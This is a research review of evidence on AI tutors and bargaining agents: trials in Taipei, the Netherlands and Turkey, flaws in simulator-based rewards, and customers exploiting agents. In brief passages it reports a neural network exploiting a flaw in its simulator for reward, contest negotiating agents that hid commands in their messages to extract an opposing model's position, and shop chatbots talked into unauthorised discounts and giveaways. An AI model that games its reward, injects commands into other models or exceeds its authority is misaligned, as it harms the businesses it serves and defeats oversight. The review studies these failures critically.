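The five trials without a significant difference had between 69 and 212 students. Even the largest could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so these trials don't show that the policies were useless, but they are evidence that a policy's success with a student model is a poor predictor of a large gain in a classroom. The list may also overstate the benefits of adaptive teaching, because researchers are less likely to publish a failed trial.

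### The same chatbot with a different order of problems

Chung and colleagues ran their trial with the Taipei city government at ten high schools, where 1,047 students enrolled in a five-month course in 2025. The course had ten modules of recorded lectures and practice problems, and students who passed earned a certificate they could use in university applications. Homework typically required 15 problems per module from a bank of 40, at four levels of difficulty. Students had to solve each problem before getting the next.

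Every student had the same GPT-4o chatbot, which could see the solution to the current problem and was instructed not to give direct answers. The two groups differed only in the order of their problems, so the trial did not compare having an AI tutor with having none. One group worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard, while a planning program chose the difficulty of each new problem for the other group. Both groups had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module. At the end, students took a paper exam at school without digital devices, and graders from outside the schools marked it.

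The planner represents a student's skill by the number of serious attempts the student would need to solve a standard problem. This number falls towards a floor as the student practises. After each problem, the distance to the floor shrinks:

new distance = old distance × e^(−s × (1.2 + d))

Here s is the student's learning speed and d is the problem's difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. Suppose a student with a learning speed of 0.3 needs four attempts at first and could eventually need only one, so the distance starts at 3. An easy problem multiplies that distance by 0.70, and the student then needs about 3.1 attempts. A very hard problem multiplies it by 0.28, which brings the student down to about 1.9 attempts.

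A student's starting point, floor and speed are unknown, so the planner keeps a list of possibilities drawn from earlier students and gives each a probability. After the student solves a problem, a language model counts the serious attempts in the successive versions of the code, ignoring changes such as corrected typing errors. For example, the planner might give equal probability to two possibilities, one that predicts two attempts on average and one that predicts five. If the student needs two, which has a 27% chance under the first possibility and an 8% chance under the second, the probability of the first rises from 50% to 76%. To choose the next problem, the planner simulates 50 runs of ten problems for each level of difficulty and picks the level with the highest average reward.

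The planner also uses the chatbot conversations. A language model rates their quality, and this rating helps predict at the start of a module whether the student will learn quickly or slowly.

### A simulated reward that measured difficulty

The planner's reward measures how closely a problem's difficulty matches the level that a rule prescribes for the student's current skill, not how much the student learns. It is 1 for a match and drops by 0.25 for each level of mismatch. The rule prescribes easy problems until the student has covered 40% of the distance to the floor, then medium, then hard, and very hard problems after 80%. Chung and colleagues set these thresholds by hand, using a pilot course with 52 students in the summer of 2024. They then compared several methods on simulated students based on ten pilot participants whose records they had kept out of training.

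| Method of choosing the next problem | Simulated reward | Average difficulty (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.942 | 2.7 |
| Planner that looks only one problem ahead | 0.931 | 2.6 |
| Neural network trained in the simulator | 0.898 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge tracing | 0.673 | 1.1 |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 0.578 | 0.8 |
| Random order | 0.499 | 1.6 |

Much of the planner's large lead over the fixed order comes from the simulator's assumptions. The planner uses the same equations that determine how the simulated students learn. In those equations, a harder problem always teaches more, even to a beginner who has no idea how to start it. The neural network initially learned to exploit this flaw in the simulator by setting the hardest problems every time, and the researchers had to add a penalty on the first three problems to stop it.

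Under the published formulas, leaving out the extra penalties, a policy that gives the example student only very hard problems earns an average reward of about 0.93 over 15 problems, compared with about 0.62 for the fixed order. Two very hard problems are enough to bring the simulated student to the level at which the rule prescribes very hard problems, so the policy's choices soon match the rule. A real beginner might give up instead, which the simulated student can't do.

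Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is informative only if its equations reflect real learning, and they treat the trial as the main test of their method. The planner they deployed had to assign minimum numbers of medium, hard and very hard problems, so it could not repeat one level throughout.

### What happened on the exam

The students with the planner scored 0.156 standard deviations higher on the exam (p = 0.031), or 0.150 after adjustment for school, grade and background. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but it could not have predicted the size, because a score for matching difficulty doesn't convert into exam points. The trial tested only the planner and the fixed order, so it doesn't show whether looking ahead is worthwhile or whether the features drawn from students' code and chats matter. In simulation, those features raised the reward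 slightly, from 0.935 to 0.942.

The 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted effect runs from about 0.015 to 0.30, or from a third of a point to about seven points on the exam. If the true effect were exactly 0.156, a trial of this size would reach statistical significance only about 58% of the time, and the significant results would tend to overstate the effect.

The analysis excludes 277 of the 1,047 students. Of these, 94 did not complete the exam, 29 were in a classroom where the researchers flagged cheating, and 154 were final-year students on a faster schedule. The exclusion rates were nearly equal, at 26.7% with the fixed order and 26.2% with the planner, so it is unlikely that one group lost more of its weak students. The final-year exclusion matters more because it was not in the researchers' advance plan. Delays meant that the planner started a month into those students' course,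 about halfway through, which is a reasonable ground for excluding them and applies to both groups. With them included, though, the effect falls to 0.116 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Among the final-year students alone, the estimate is slightly negative, at about −0.06.

Chung and colleagues translate the gain into six to nine months of schooling. They assume that students in a strong school system gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year, so 0.15 equals half to three quarters of a year. The same source gives a pooled range of 0.15 to 0.21 a year, which would make the gain roughly nine to twelve months. Neither conversion is very meaningful here, because the benchmarks describe general skills but this exam covered the material of one course.

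Students new to Python gained 0.215 standard deviations, while those with some experience gained almost nothing (0.008). The mathematics tutor also helped lower performers more, but the difference between the two groups in Taipei was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

### More effort or harder problems

Both groups completed nearly the same number of practice problems, but students with the planner made about 77 more attempts over the course and spent more time. Students who made more attempts or spent more time scored higher on the exam. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, attributes almost the entire gain to this extra effort. Since nobody randomized effort, something else might have raised both effort and exam scores. Chung and colleagues calculate that a moderate unmeasured correlation between the two, about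 0.3, would be enough to remove the estimated effect.

If effort explains the result, the planner worked for a reason missing from its simulator, where students learn from each problem by a fixed formula and have no changing motivation. Chung and colleagues did intend the difficulty rule to keep students engaged, an idea from education research, and the trial supports that idea better than it supports the simulator's equations.

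Another explanation is that the planner simply set harder problems, which could be done without a planner. Chung and colleagues reject this based on their pilot, where some students got problems of random difficulty. Average difficulty had no significant relation to exam scores in the pilot, but the analysis covered only 28 students, and the estimate was positive and very imprecise (0.417 standard deviations per level, with a standard error of 0.358). A stronger argument is that beginners gained most in the main trial, whereas in the pilot harder problems went with better results mainly among students who already knew some Python. A third group with a harder fixed order would have settled the question.

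### A gain that disappeared with Dutch students

The learned policy in Taipei chose problems but did not change the conversation. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a program that changes how a chatbot teaches. The program, a router, reads the subject and topic of a new conversation and picks one of 20 sets of teaching instructions. One set has the tutor ask guiding questions, and another has the student explain the topic to the tutor. A language model then answers 14 yes-or-no questions about the finished conversation, such as whether the student showed understanding, and the weighted answers form the reward. The researchers set the weights based on how well each answer correlated with human-labelled learning outcomes.

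The researchers first trained the router with simulated students of three types: motivated, mediocre and unmotivated. In March and April 2026, they randomly assigned 359 Dutch high-school students to either the router or the expert-written instructions already in use on a commercial tutoring platform. The students held 656 conversations in 13 subjects.

| | Router | Existing instructions |
|---|---|---|
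| Reward with simulated students | 0.694 | 0.647 |
| Reward with real students | 0.565 | 0.569 |
| Real conversations followed by exercises | 19.1% | 19.6% |

The gain of 0.047 in simulation did not appear with real students, where the difference was −0.004 (p = 0.635). Scores for the existing instructions were also 0.078 lower with real students, even though the researchers had adjusted the scoring formula to align simulated and real scores. Since the same kind of automatic judge scored both settings, the students' behaviour is the most likely reason for the drop.

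The router in the benchmark trained for 16,000 steps, while the live one trained for only 2,000 before it began to learn from real conversations. The researchers shortened the training to keep the live router from fitting the simulated students too closely. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the fully trained router would have done with real students, and the extra training on the simulator might have made it better or worse.

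The live router's choices suggest that the simulator had also ranked the teaching strategies wrongly. In simulation, the router settled on an analytical style for 11 of the 13 subjects. With real students, it moved towards scaffolding, in which the tutor gives support step by step. Chang and colleagues call this a successful transfer. It shows that the router could adapt to real data, but also that the router had to change a preference it had learned in simulation.

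Some results favoured the router. In conversations of at least five turns, students with the router finished about three turns sooner (p = 0.007), and the judge's score did not drop. In about a fifth of its conversations, the router chose instructions at random according to its estimated probabilities instead of always using the most probable one, and 28.1% of those conversations led to exercises. The improvement was not statistically significant and, with so few conversations, could easily be chance. Moving on to exercises is also a sign of interest rather than learning, since a student who already understands the topic has good reason to skip them.

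### What each trial compares

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of work up to the end of August 2026, sorts 88 studies of language-model tutors by the strongest claim about learners that each could support.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| Quality of single responses or components | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching | 49 |
| Students' later behaviour or success in the task | 17 |
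| Learning measured with real students | 9 |
| Transfer to new material, or a delayed test | 1 |

Only ten of the 88 studies in the review measured human learning. Adak and colleagues don't consider the other 78 failures, since many set out to build a simulator or a scoring method. But 62 of the studies gave the tutor an explicit teaching strategy, and only ten of those checked whether students learned. Adak and colleagues don't pool the effects, because the trials differ too much in subject, length and comparison group. Their answer to the question in the title is a conditional yes, with gains that depend on how the tutor structures its help, whether students engage, and when the test takes place.

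The comparison group largely determines what a positive result means. A 2025 trial by Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with active learning in class, where students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture, and reported that the AI tutor did better. That result can help a university decide whether to use such a tutor, but it doesn't show which of two AI tutors a developer should deploy. Tutor CoPilot pairs human tutors with a language model, so a trial of it measures the effect of the two together. Ruffle&Riley raised students' engagement but gave no significant short-term advantage over reading. If its developers had used engagement as the reward, they would have counted it as a success.

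The Taipei trial comes closest of these to testing a learned policy, because both groups had the same course and chatbot. But its policy selected exercises, so its gain is not evidence for tutors trained on the outcomes of simulated conversations, such as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' mathematics tutor or Yang and colleagues' chess tutor. The Dutch trial doesn't measure what those tutors would achieve either, because it tested a choice among fixed instructions.

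### Checking a tutoring reward against an exam

Training an AI tutor requires a score right after each conversation. To check whether that score rewards learning, researchers need to score conversations with students who later take a test without help. Good practice results are not enough, because in a Turkish high-school trial practice results improved while exam results fell.

The Taipei trial has both kinds of record. The simplest measure, problems completed, would have missed the planner's benefit, because the two groups completed similar numbers of problems (p = 0.905) but had different exam scores. This is partly because most students stopped once they had done the required homework. Any platform that sets a fixed amount of work would have the same difficulty.

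The number of attempts was more closely related to students' results. In a separate analysis, the count of serious attempts explained 14% of the variation in results, and the raw count of submissions explained 8%. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.37 and 0.28 in absolute value. The larger correlation is useful for a measure that a program can collect automatically, but it leaves 86% of the variation unexplained.

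The number of attempts would also make a poor reward, because a high number can be a good or a bad sign. The planner treats many attempts as a sign that a student hasn't yet learned the material. In the mediation analysis, students who made more attempts did better on the exam, presumably because they had worked harder. To earn the reward, a tutor could lower the number by setting trivial problems or giving heavy hints, or raise it by confusing students on purpose.

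The trial's only direct measure of the conversations is a language model's rating of chat quality on a scale from 1 to 10. The rating rises when students ask for explanations and falls when they ask for answers. Ratings were higher in the group with the planner (p < 0.001), which also did better on the exam. This agreement between ratings and exam scores is encouraging, but it is only one comparison between two groups. The analyses that relate activity to exam scores use attempts and time, not the chat rating.

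Even a strong correlation between conversation ratings and exam results across students could mislead. Able students tend to ask better questions and do better in exams, so ratings of their conversations would predict their exam results even if the tutor had taught them nothing. If the ratings are used as a reward, changes to the tutor that raise them should also raise exam results. To test this, researchers need to randomize how the tutor talks.

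Chung and colleagues also randomly assigned each student's chatbot one of three teaching styles. The first prompted students to put the problem in their own words and explain their reasoning, the second gave structured, repetitive practice with immediate feedback, and the third acted as a friendly fellow learner. Exam results did not differ significantly between the styles. Students with the explain-your-reasoning chatbot scored 0.10 standard deviations below those with the fellow learner, with an interval from about −0.26 to 0.06.

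This result bears directly on rewards that favour one way of teaching, such as the term for Socratic questions in the chess tutor's reward. A style that draws out students' reasoning had little or no advantage in Taipei. The trial provides less evidence about penalties for giving away answers, because all three versions had instructions not to.

The Dutch trial is a weaker check. Chang and colleagues found that the judge's score was higher in conversations that led to exercises (0.599) than in the rest (0.560, p = 0.037). This links the score to what students did afterwards, but the difference is small, and doing exercises doesn't show that students learned. Exercise results exist only for the roughly one in five conversations after which students chose to practise, and those students probably differ from the others.

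Changing the measure can change which policy looks best. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns which hint or other help to offer after a wrong answer. The researchers evaluated 43,000 such forms of help with data from a million students and found trade-offs between policies optimized for different goals. Data on that scale can show which hint works best on a given measure, but the measure itself has to be chosen on other grounds.

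There is therefore little evidence for any in-chat tutoring reward. A developer could gather more without a new trial, because the Taipei platform logged every conversation and the students later took the exam. Chung and colleagues have made replication data available. If the data include the conversations, or the researchers agree to score them, the developer could test a proposed reward on the old logs to see whether it predicts exam results and whether it wrongly favours one of the three teaching styles. A reward that put one style far ahead would conflict with the exam results. A reward that passed would still need testing with tutors that differ more, since all three versions used the same language model and rule against giving answers.

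## How people change their behaviour towards an agent

Most of the bargaining experiments measured how people behaved in one or a few games with an agent. A simulator's words vary, but the probabilities behind them stay the same however many conversations it has with the agent, unless a developer changes them. Such a simulator is often called frozen. People remember earlier conversations, so a customer who got a discount by complaining will probably complain again, and may tell friends about it.

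A simulator can accurately reflect how people behave on the day of the test and become inaccurate after the agent goes live, because people change their behaviour in response to the agent. Simulating last year's customers more accurately doesn't solve this problem, since they had never used the agent.

### A seller that gives way

By 2024, more than 200 online sellers were using bargaining chatbots, according to *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate with its AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In a hypothetical example, a chatbot sells a product that costs the seller 60 to customers who can pay up to 100. It opens at 100 and lowers the price by 5 at each refusal. The simulated customer, built from records of people who were new to the seller, refuses once and buys at 95, so the seller's surplus (the price minus the cost) is 35.

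After a few months, customers notice that each refusal lowers the price by 5. They now refuse six times and buy at 100 − 6 × 5 = 70, which leaves a surplus of 10. The seller's policy hasn't changed, and it still scores 35 in the simulator.

The loss depends on the share of customers, s, who know the pattern. The average surplus is 35 − 25s. A seller that always asks 80 earns 20 per sale, assuming that everyone accepts. The seller that gives way earns more until 60% of customers have learned to refuse, and less after that. A test with newcomers would show that giving way earns more at first, but not that it earns less later.

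### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this problem for predictive models in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

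Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest rate enough to add 0.2 points to the real risk. The bank predicts 10%, and 12% default. It retrains its model and predicts 12%, and 12.4% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the share that defaults both settle at 12.5%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces would not change it.

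Retraining settles here because borrowers respond only mildly to the prediction. If each predicted point added 1.5 points of real risk, the prediction would go from 10% to 25% to 47.5% and never match the real risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if a small change in the model has only a small effect on people's behaviour and the measure of error has a suitably regular shape. If any of their conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A stable model may still not be the best one, because a different model might have a smaller error on the data that would result from using it.

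In the seller's case, the way customers haggle corresponds to the bank's data. The score of 35 reflects how customers haggled before the seller arrived, and the score of 10 reflects how they haggled after adapting to it. The analogy isn't exact, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data whenever the bank deploys it, while the seller's customers behave differently in the first week and the tenth. The theory therefore describes customers who have finished learning, not the months when they are still learning.

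*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a newer, more optimistic result. It proves that suitably adjusted retraining can settle even when the model's influence is very strong, provided that the data contain a stable signal, roughly a pattern that persists whichever model is in use. When customers haggle, the most they can afford to pay may be such a signal, but the number of times they refuse is not, because it depends on what refusing has gained them.

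### Why a new simulator only moves the weakness

Building a new simulator from recent conversations and retraining the seller on it may not fix the problem. In those conversations, some customers refuse six times and then buy. None refused six times and was still offered the original price, because the old seller always lowered it. The new simulator therefore buys at the seventh offer, whatever the price, and the retrained seller learns to stay at 100. Its simulated surplus is 40, the highest so far.

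Real customers expect the price to fall. Suppose 70% of them leave when it doesn't and the rest pay 100, so the average surplus is 12. The developer builds a third simulator, in which 70% of customers start to leave but come back for a price of 75. The third seller learns to hold at 100 and offer 75 only to customers who are leaving, which earns an average surplus of 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 15 = 22.5 in simulation. Real customers soon discover that they can get the lower price by starting to leave, so everyone does, and the average surplus falls to 15.

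| Seller's policy | Surplus with the simulator it trained on | Surplus with experienced customers |
|---|---|---|
| Drops 5 at each refusal | 35 | 10 |
| Stays at 100 | 40 | 12 |
| Drops to 75 for customers who start to leave | 22.5 | 15 |
| Always asks 80 (not trained) | 20 | 20 |

Each new simulator corrects the previous one's mistake but makes a new one, because it copies what customers did without their reason for doing it, which is that they refuse when refusing gets them a better price. A fixed price of 80 gives them no such advantage to discover, so it earns the most from experienced customers. But it has the lowest simulated score in every round, so a developer who kept choosing by simulation would never pick it.

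The figures are invented, and in practice the rounds might lead to a better result. The third seller does earn more than the first. But the simulated scores of 35, 40 and 22.5 don't predict the results with customers, and the policy with the highest score earns only 12.

### People are less generous to cooperative machines

The example assumes that people will take advantage of an agent that gives way. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021) with simple games for small sums of money. In their Trust game, the first player can either end the game, giving both players 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player.

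The researchers told each participant whether the other player was a person or an AI system. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role. Participants in the United States expected this, but they were far less likely to return the AI's cooperation than a person's. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the game in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). The last column of the table shows the share of second players who returned cooperation, multiplied by 70 points.

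| Second player and opponent | Expected the first player to cooperate | Returned cooperation | First player's average points from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, human opponent | 79% | 75% | 53 |
| United States, AI opponent | 83% | 34% | 24 |
| Japan, human opponent | 82% | 66% | 46 |
| Japan, AI opponent | 70% | 56% | 39 |

A simulator built from games between Americans would predict 53 points for an AI agent that cooperates. With Americans who know it is a machine, the agent gets 24, less than the 30 it could have got by ending the game. In Japan, the agent still gets more by cooperating than by ending the game. The gap there between 66% and 56% was not statistically significant, though it may not be zero, but the difference between the countries was significant (p = 0.006). Americans who exploited the AI also reported less guilt than Japanese participants who did (0.7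 against 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6).

People in the American study took advantage of the AI when it earned them points, rather than simply trying to beat it. In the Stag Hunt, a game in which betraying a cooperative partner leaves the betrayer with fewer points, 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a human, and the difference was not significant. An agent that can give discounts or refunds is therefore probably more exposed to exploitation than one that can only answer questions.

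Each participant played once, without any conversation, so these experiments measure how willing people are to exploit a machine, not how they learn its habits. Other researchers have studied repeated games. According to Karpus and colleagues' 2021 paper, algorithms can learn to get people to cooperate over several rounds, but cooperation collapses once people know that they are not playing a human. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, which found that people behave more selfishly towards computers than towards humans.

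### Pupils who game the tutor

Teaching software has a longer record of people learning how a program behaves. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 use a mathematics tutoring program for two class periods. The program gave increasingly specific hints on request and told pupils whether an answer was right. Some pupils rapidly asked for hints until the program revealed the answer, or entered possible answers one after another until it accepted one. The researchers call this gaming the system.

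Two observers went through each class in a fixed order, watching one pupil at a time for 20 seconds out of the corner of their eye. Pupils spent about 3% of their time gaming, and the observers saw 24% of them do it at least once. The true share is probably higher, because each pupil was observed only eight times on average. With eight observations, a pupil who gamed for a tenth of the lesson had a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of never being seen doing it.

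The eight pupils who gamed most averaged 44% on a test afterwards, compared with 78% for those the observers never saw gaming. Much of that gap existed beforehand, as the frequent gamers had scored 8% on an earlier test and the others 49%. The gamers also did worse than 24 pupils who had started equally low but did not game (44% against 68%), but with so few pupils this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). Talking off-task was more weakly related to test scores, and the relation was not significant.

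Gaming is a problem for any reward based on success during the lesson, because the student still enters the right answer and the session looks like good teaching. A simulated student with no reason to want the lesson to end would never behave this way, so training with one would not teach a tutor to guard against it. A chatbot gives students more ways to ask for the answer than a hint button does, though the chat rating in the Taipei trial did mark such requests down.

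How much pupils game a tutor also depends on the tutor. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites an analysis of a year of records from 22 algebra lessons, in which lesson features explained more of the variation in gaming than differences between pupils did. Gaming was more common in abstract or ambiguous lessons. This is performativity, since changing a lesson changes how pupils treat it. A simulator fitted to pupils in one lesson may therefore fail in another.

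*Gaming the System: A Retrospective Look* reports that the 2004 study set out to examine off-task behaviour in general, and that a study designed to test a single hypothesis would not have included gaming. A simulated student written from a list of expected behaviours would likewise leave out any that its designers did not expect.

### A contest between people who wrote negotiators

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues studied people who adapt by rewriting an agent's instructions. They had 253 participants from more than 50 countries write instructions for a negotiating agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Participants tried out their agents on the sale of a used lamp, and the researchers then tested the agents on the sale of a table, a case the participants had not seen. After getting the results, participants revised their instructions for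 the final round, in which every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job. The contest produced about 120,000 negotiations.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that led the opposing model to reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for better terms. Such commands would not work on a person, so its success is weak evidence of how it would do with human buyers. It also ranked in the bottom 4% for how satisfied its counterparts were. The best all-round agent prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep opponents from reading its plans.

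There is less evidence from human opponents. By March 2024, 259 people had held 1,550 negotiations with the agents, which would be about six per agent if spread over all 253. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 per agent. Satisfaction ratings by people and by AI counterparts correlated at 0.54, which supports using simulated ratings for that one measure.

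The contest shows that people find and exploit the habits of language models when there is a prize, and look for defences too. It doesn't measure how much an unchanged agent loses as others learn, because everyone could revise at once and the final round used new scenarios. Vaccaro and colleagues studied single encounters and left repeated ones to future research.

### Shops that gave too much away

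Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the fullest account of an agent that dealt repeatedly with the same customers. One of Anthropic's Claude models ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting the prices and talking to customers over the staff's messaging system. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some items away. When one of them pointed out that nearly all of its customers were employees and so qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

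The developers then gave the shopkeeper newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as its manager (Anthropic, *Project Vend: Phase two*, 2025). The number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the sale. This resembles the seller that learns to hold its price but makes other concessions, although Anthropic doesn't say how much of the change came from customers' pressure and how much from the manager's own leniency.

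The customers' behaviour changed as well. Staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, largely because, as Anthropic put it, they had "moved on to other tricks". One persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a large group of colleagues had voted a certain way, and the shopkeeper announced that a member of staff was now chief executive. Staff made fewer attempts over the following months, so Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run the shop in their newsroom, where the reporters found new ways to get free goods.

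These customers were unusual because they worked for an AI company, enjoyed testing the shopkeeper and knew that their tricks helped to find its faults. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act like a friend instead of a business. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, had earlier built a simulated version of the shop, and Anthropic concludes that such simulations "only get you so far".

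Cases outside a company's own tests are harder to verify. According to the Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, a British shop owner wrote on Reddit that a customer had persuaded the shop's chatbot to offer 25% off, bargained it up to 80%, and placed an order for more than £8,000. Hinojosa writes in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the chatbot, and that it produced a discount code although it had no authority to offer discounts. As in the concession example, each further push got the customer a better price, but the story rests on the owner's anonymous post.

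Chatbots can make bad commitments without being manipulated. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a BMW dealer's chatbot that mistakenly offered a customer too much for a car, and contrasts it with a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into agreeing to sell a Tahoe for $1. *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible* (Tom's Guide) reports that a passenger believed what the airline's chatbot told him, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him a partial refund. A simulator might catch errors like those in the BMW and Air Canada cases, because an ordinary customer can trigger them.

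Some popular stories about customers manipulating bots are probably false. In 2026, viral posts claimed that users had got McDonald's and Chipotle's customer-service bots to write software. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that a source described the McDonald's screenshots as probably fraudulent, and that Chipotle called the post about its bot a doctored image. The number of viral stories is therefore a poor guide to how often customers manipulate bots.

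### Almost no direct tests

To find out whether an agent's gains from simulation shrink as customers learn, researchers would have to train the agent with a frozen simulator and then follow the same people through many encounters with it. None of the studies and cases above did this.

| Evidence | How the agent got its policy | Repeated encounters with the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, both studies | It copied how often people cooperated | No, one game each |
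| Baker and colleagues | A hand-built tutor with a running estimate of each pupil's skills | Yes, over two lessons |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Participants' written instructions | Several negotiations, with a different agent each time |
| Project Vend | A general model with instructions and tools | Yes, over months |
| British shop | Unknown | No, one customer |

The support for this kind of decay therefore comes from theory and from studies of other kinds of agent. Project Vend is the closest example, but it had no comparison group, and its developers changed the AI shopkeeper while customers were learning how to deal with it.

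A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could pay people to bargain ten times with the same simulator-trained seller, let them exchange tips, and add newcomers in every round. If experienced buyers paid less than newcomers in the same round, experience would be the likely reason, since both groups would face the same seller. The researchers would have to track who dropped out, because people who dislike haggling might leave early and make the remaining buyers look more skilled.

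### Why the damage may be small

Many customers have little chance to learn how an agent behaves. Someone who buys a mattress every ten years will probably meet the seller's chatbot once. In the concession example, the seller that gives way is the better choice until 60% of customers know the pattern. But a single post can spread tips to thousands of people who have never used the bot.

Many people don't take advantage of an agent when they could. A third of American participants and more than half of Japanese ones returned the AI's cooperation when betraying it would have earned them 100 points instead of 70. In the 2004 study, observers saw only about a quarter of the pupils game the tutor. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* estimates that between 10% and 40% of students game at least some of the time, depending on the system.

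People's learning can also improve an agent's results, as it may have done when people played a cooking game with Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents. A regular customer may learn which details a service agent needs. A simulator that doesn't learn would then underestimate the agent's long-run results.

Developers can train with a mixture of simulated customers, but the mixture has to include enough experienced ones. If half refuse once and half refuse six times, the seller that gives way earns 22.5 on average, and training would still select it over the fixed price of 80. If 70% refuse six times, it earns 17.5 and the fixed price earns more. Developers don't have to guess the proportion if they use a simulated opponent that learns during training, like the one Kwon and colleagues taught to object to repeated demands, but that opponent can only learn the tactics that its own training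 makes available.

Updating an agent based on how real people behave has worked at least once. The Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System* reports that gaming fell by half when a tutor responded to pupils who gamed it. Such changes need checking for side effects. *Modeling and Understanding Students' Off-Task Behavior* warns that discouraging pupils from going off-task may lead them to game the tutor instead.

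Limits on what an agent may concede don't depend on predicting how customers will behave. A rule that the seller never goes below 85 would guarantee a surplus of at least 25 on each sale, however many times customers refuse, but the seller would lose customers who won't pay that much. Anthropic found that one of its most effective changes was to make the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

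## Outcomes measured after the conversation ends

Some effects of a conversation appear only after it ends. A customer who learns to refuse the first offer changes the seller's next conversation. A student who solved every exercise with a tutor's help may fail the exam, a buyer may regret the price, and a customer may discover that the refund never arrived. An agent's score leaves out these effects if it depends only on how the conversation ended.

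A score from simulated conversations can hold for real people and still measure the wrong outcome. Suppose a simulator predicts that students will answer 90% of their exercises correctly with a new tutor, and real students do. If the school bought the tutor to improve exam results, the accurate prediction doesn't show whether exam results will improve, and a more realistic simulator won't help.

### Better practice and worse exams

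*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of two AI mathematics tutors with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The trial ran in about fifty classes and covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Independent graders marked both the practice and the exam, and both counted towards the students' grades.

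The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the practice period. The control group had textbooks and notes. The second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that was instructed to help with the current problem and do as the student asked. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with safeguards. Teachers gave it the correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to ask for the student's own work first, give hints in small steps, and never reveal the full solution.

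An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results in detail. Each tutor's score in the table is the control group's average plus that tutor's estimated effect, as a percentage of the available marks.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% relative to the control group but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor, whose safeguards prevented this harm, raised practice scores by 127% but left exam scores about the same. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on exam scores runs from about three points below the control group to two points above, so although it raised practice scores by 36 points, it probably raised exam scores by two at most.

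The practice scores would have led a developer choosing between the two tutors to pick GPT Tutor, whose students also did better on the exam. But they would have led a school deciding whether to give students GPT Base or nothing to choose GPT Base, and its students would have learned less than without it.

### Copying, and not noticing

Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a crutch. The most common message students sent it was a request for the answer. When the researchers made the same request ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, so its mistakes may instead have taught students the wrong method. But the researchers found no significant sign that students did worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base had solved with faulty reasoning. Students would also be expected to notice arithmetic mistakes more often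 than faulty reasoning, but both lowered practice scores by similar amounts. This indirect evidence is consistent with students copying answers without reading them closely.

Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages and spent 13% more time with the chatbot. Over the four sessions, they increasingly asked for help or tried the problem themselves instead of asking for the answer.

Students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but they hadn't. Ratings collected at the end of the conversation would therefore have favoured both tutors over textbooks, or at least not counted against them.

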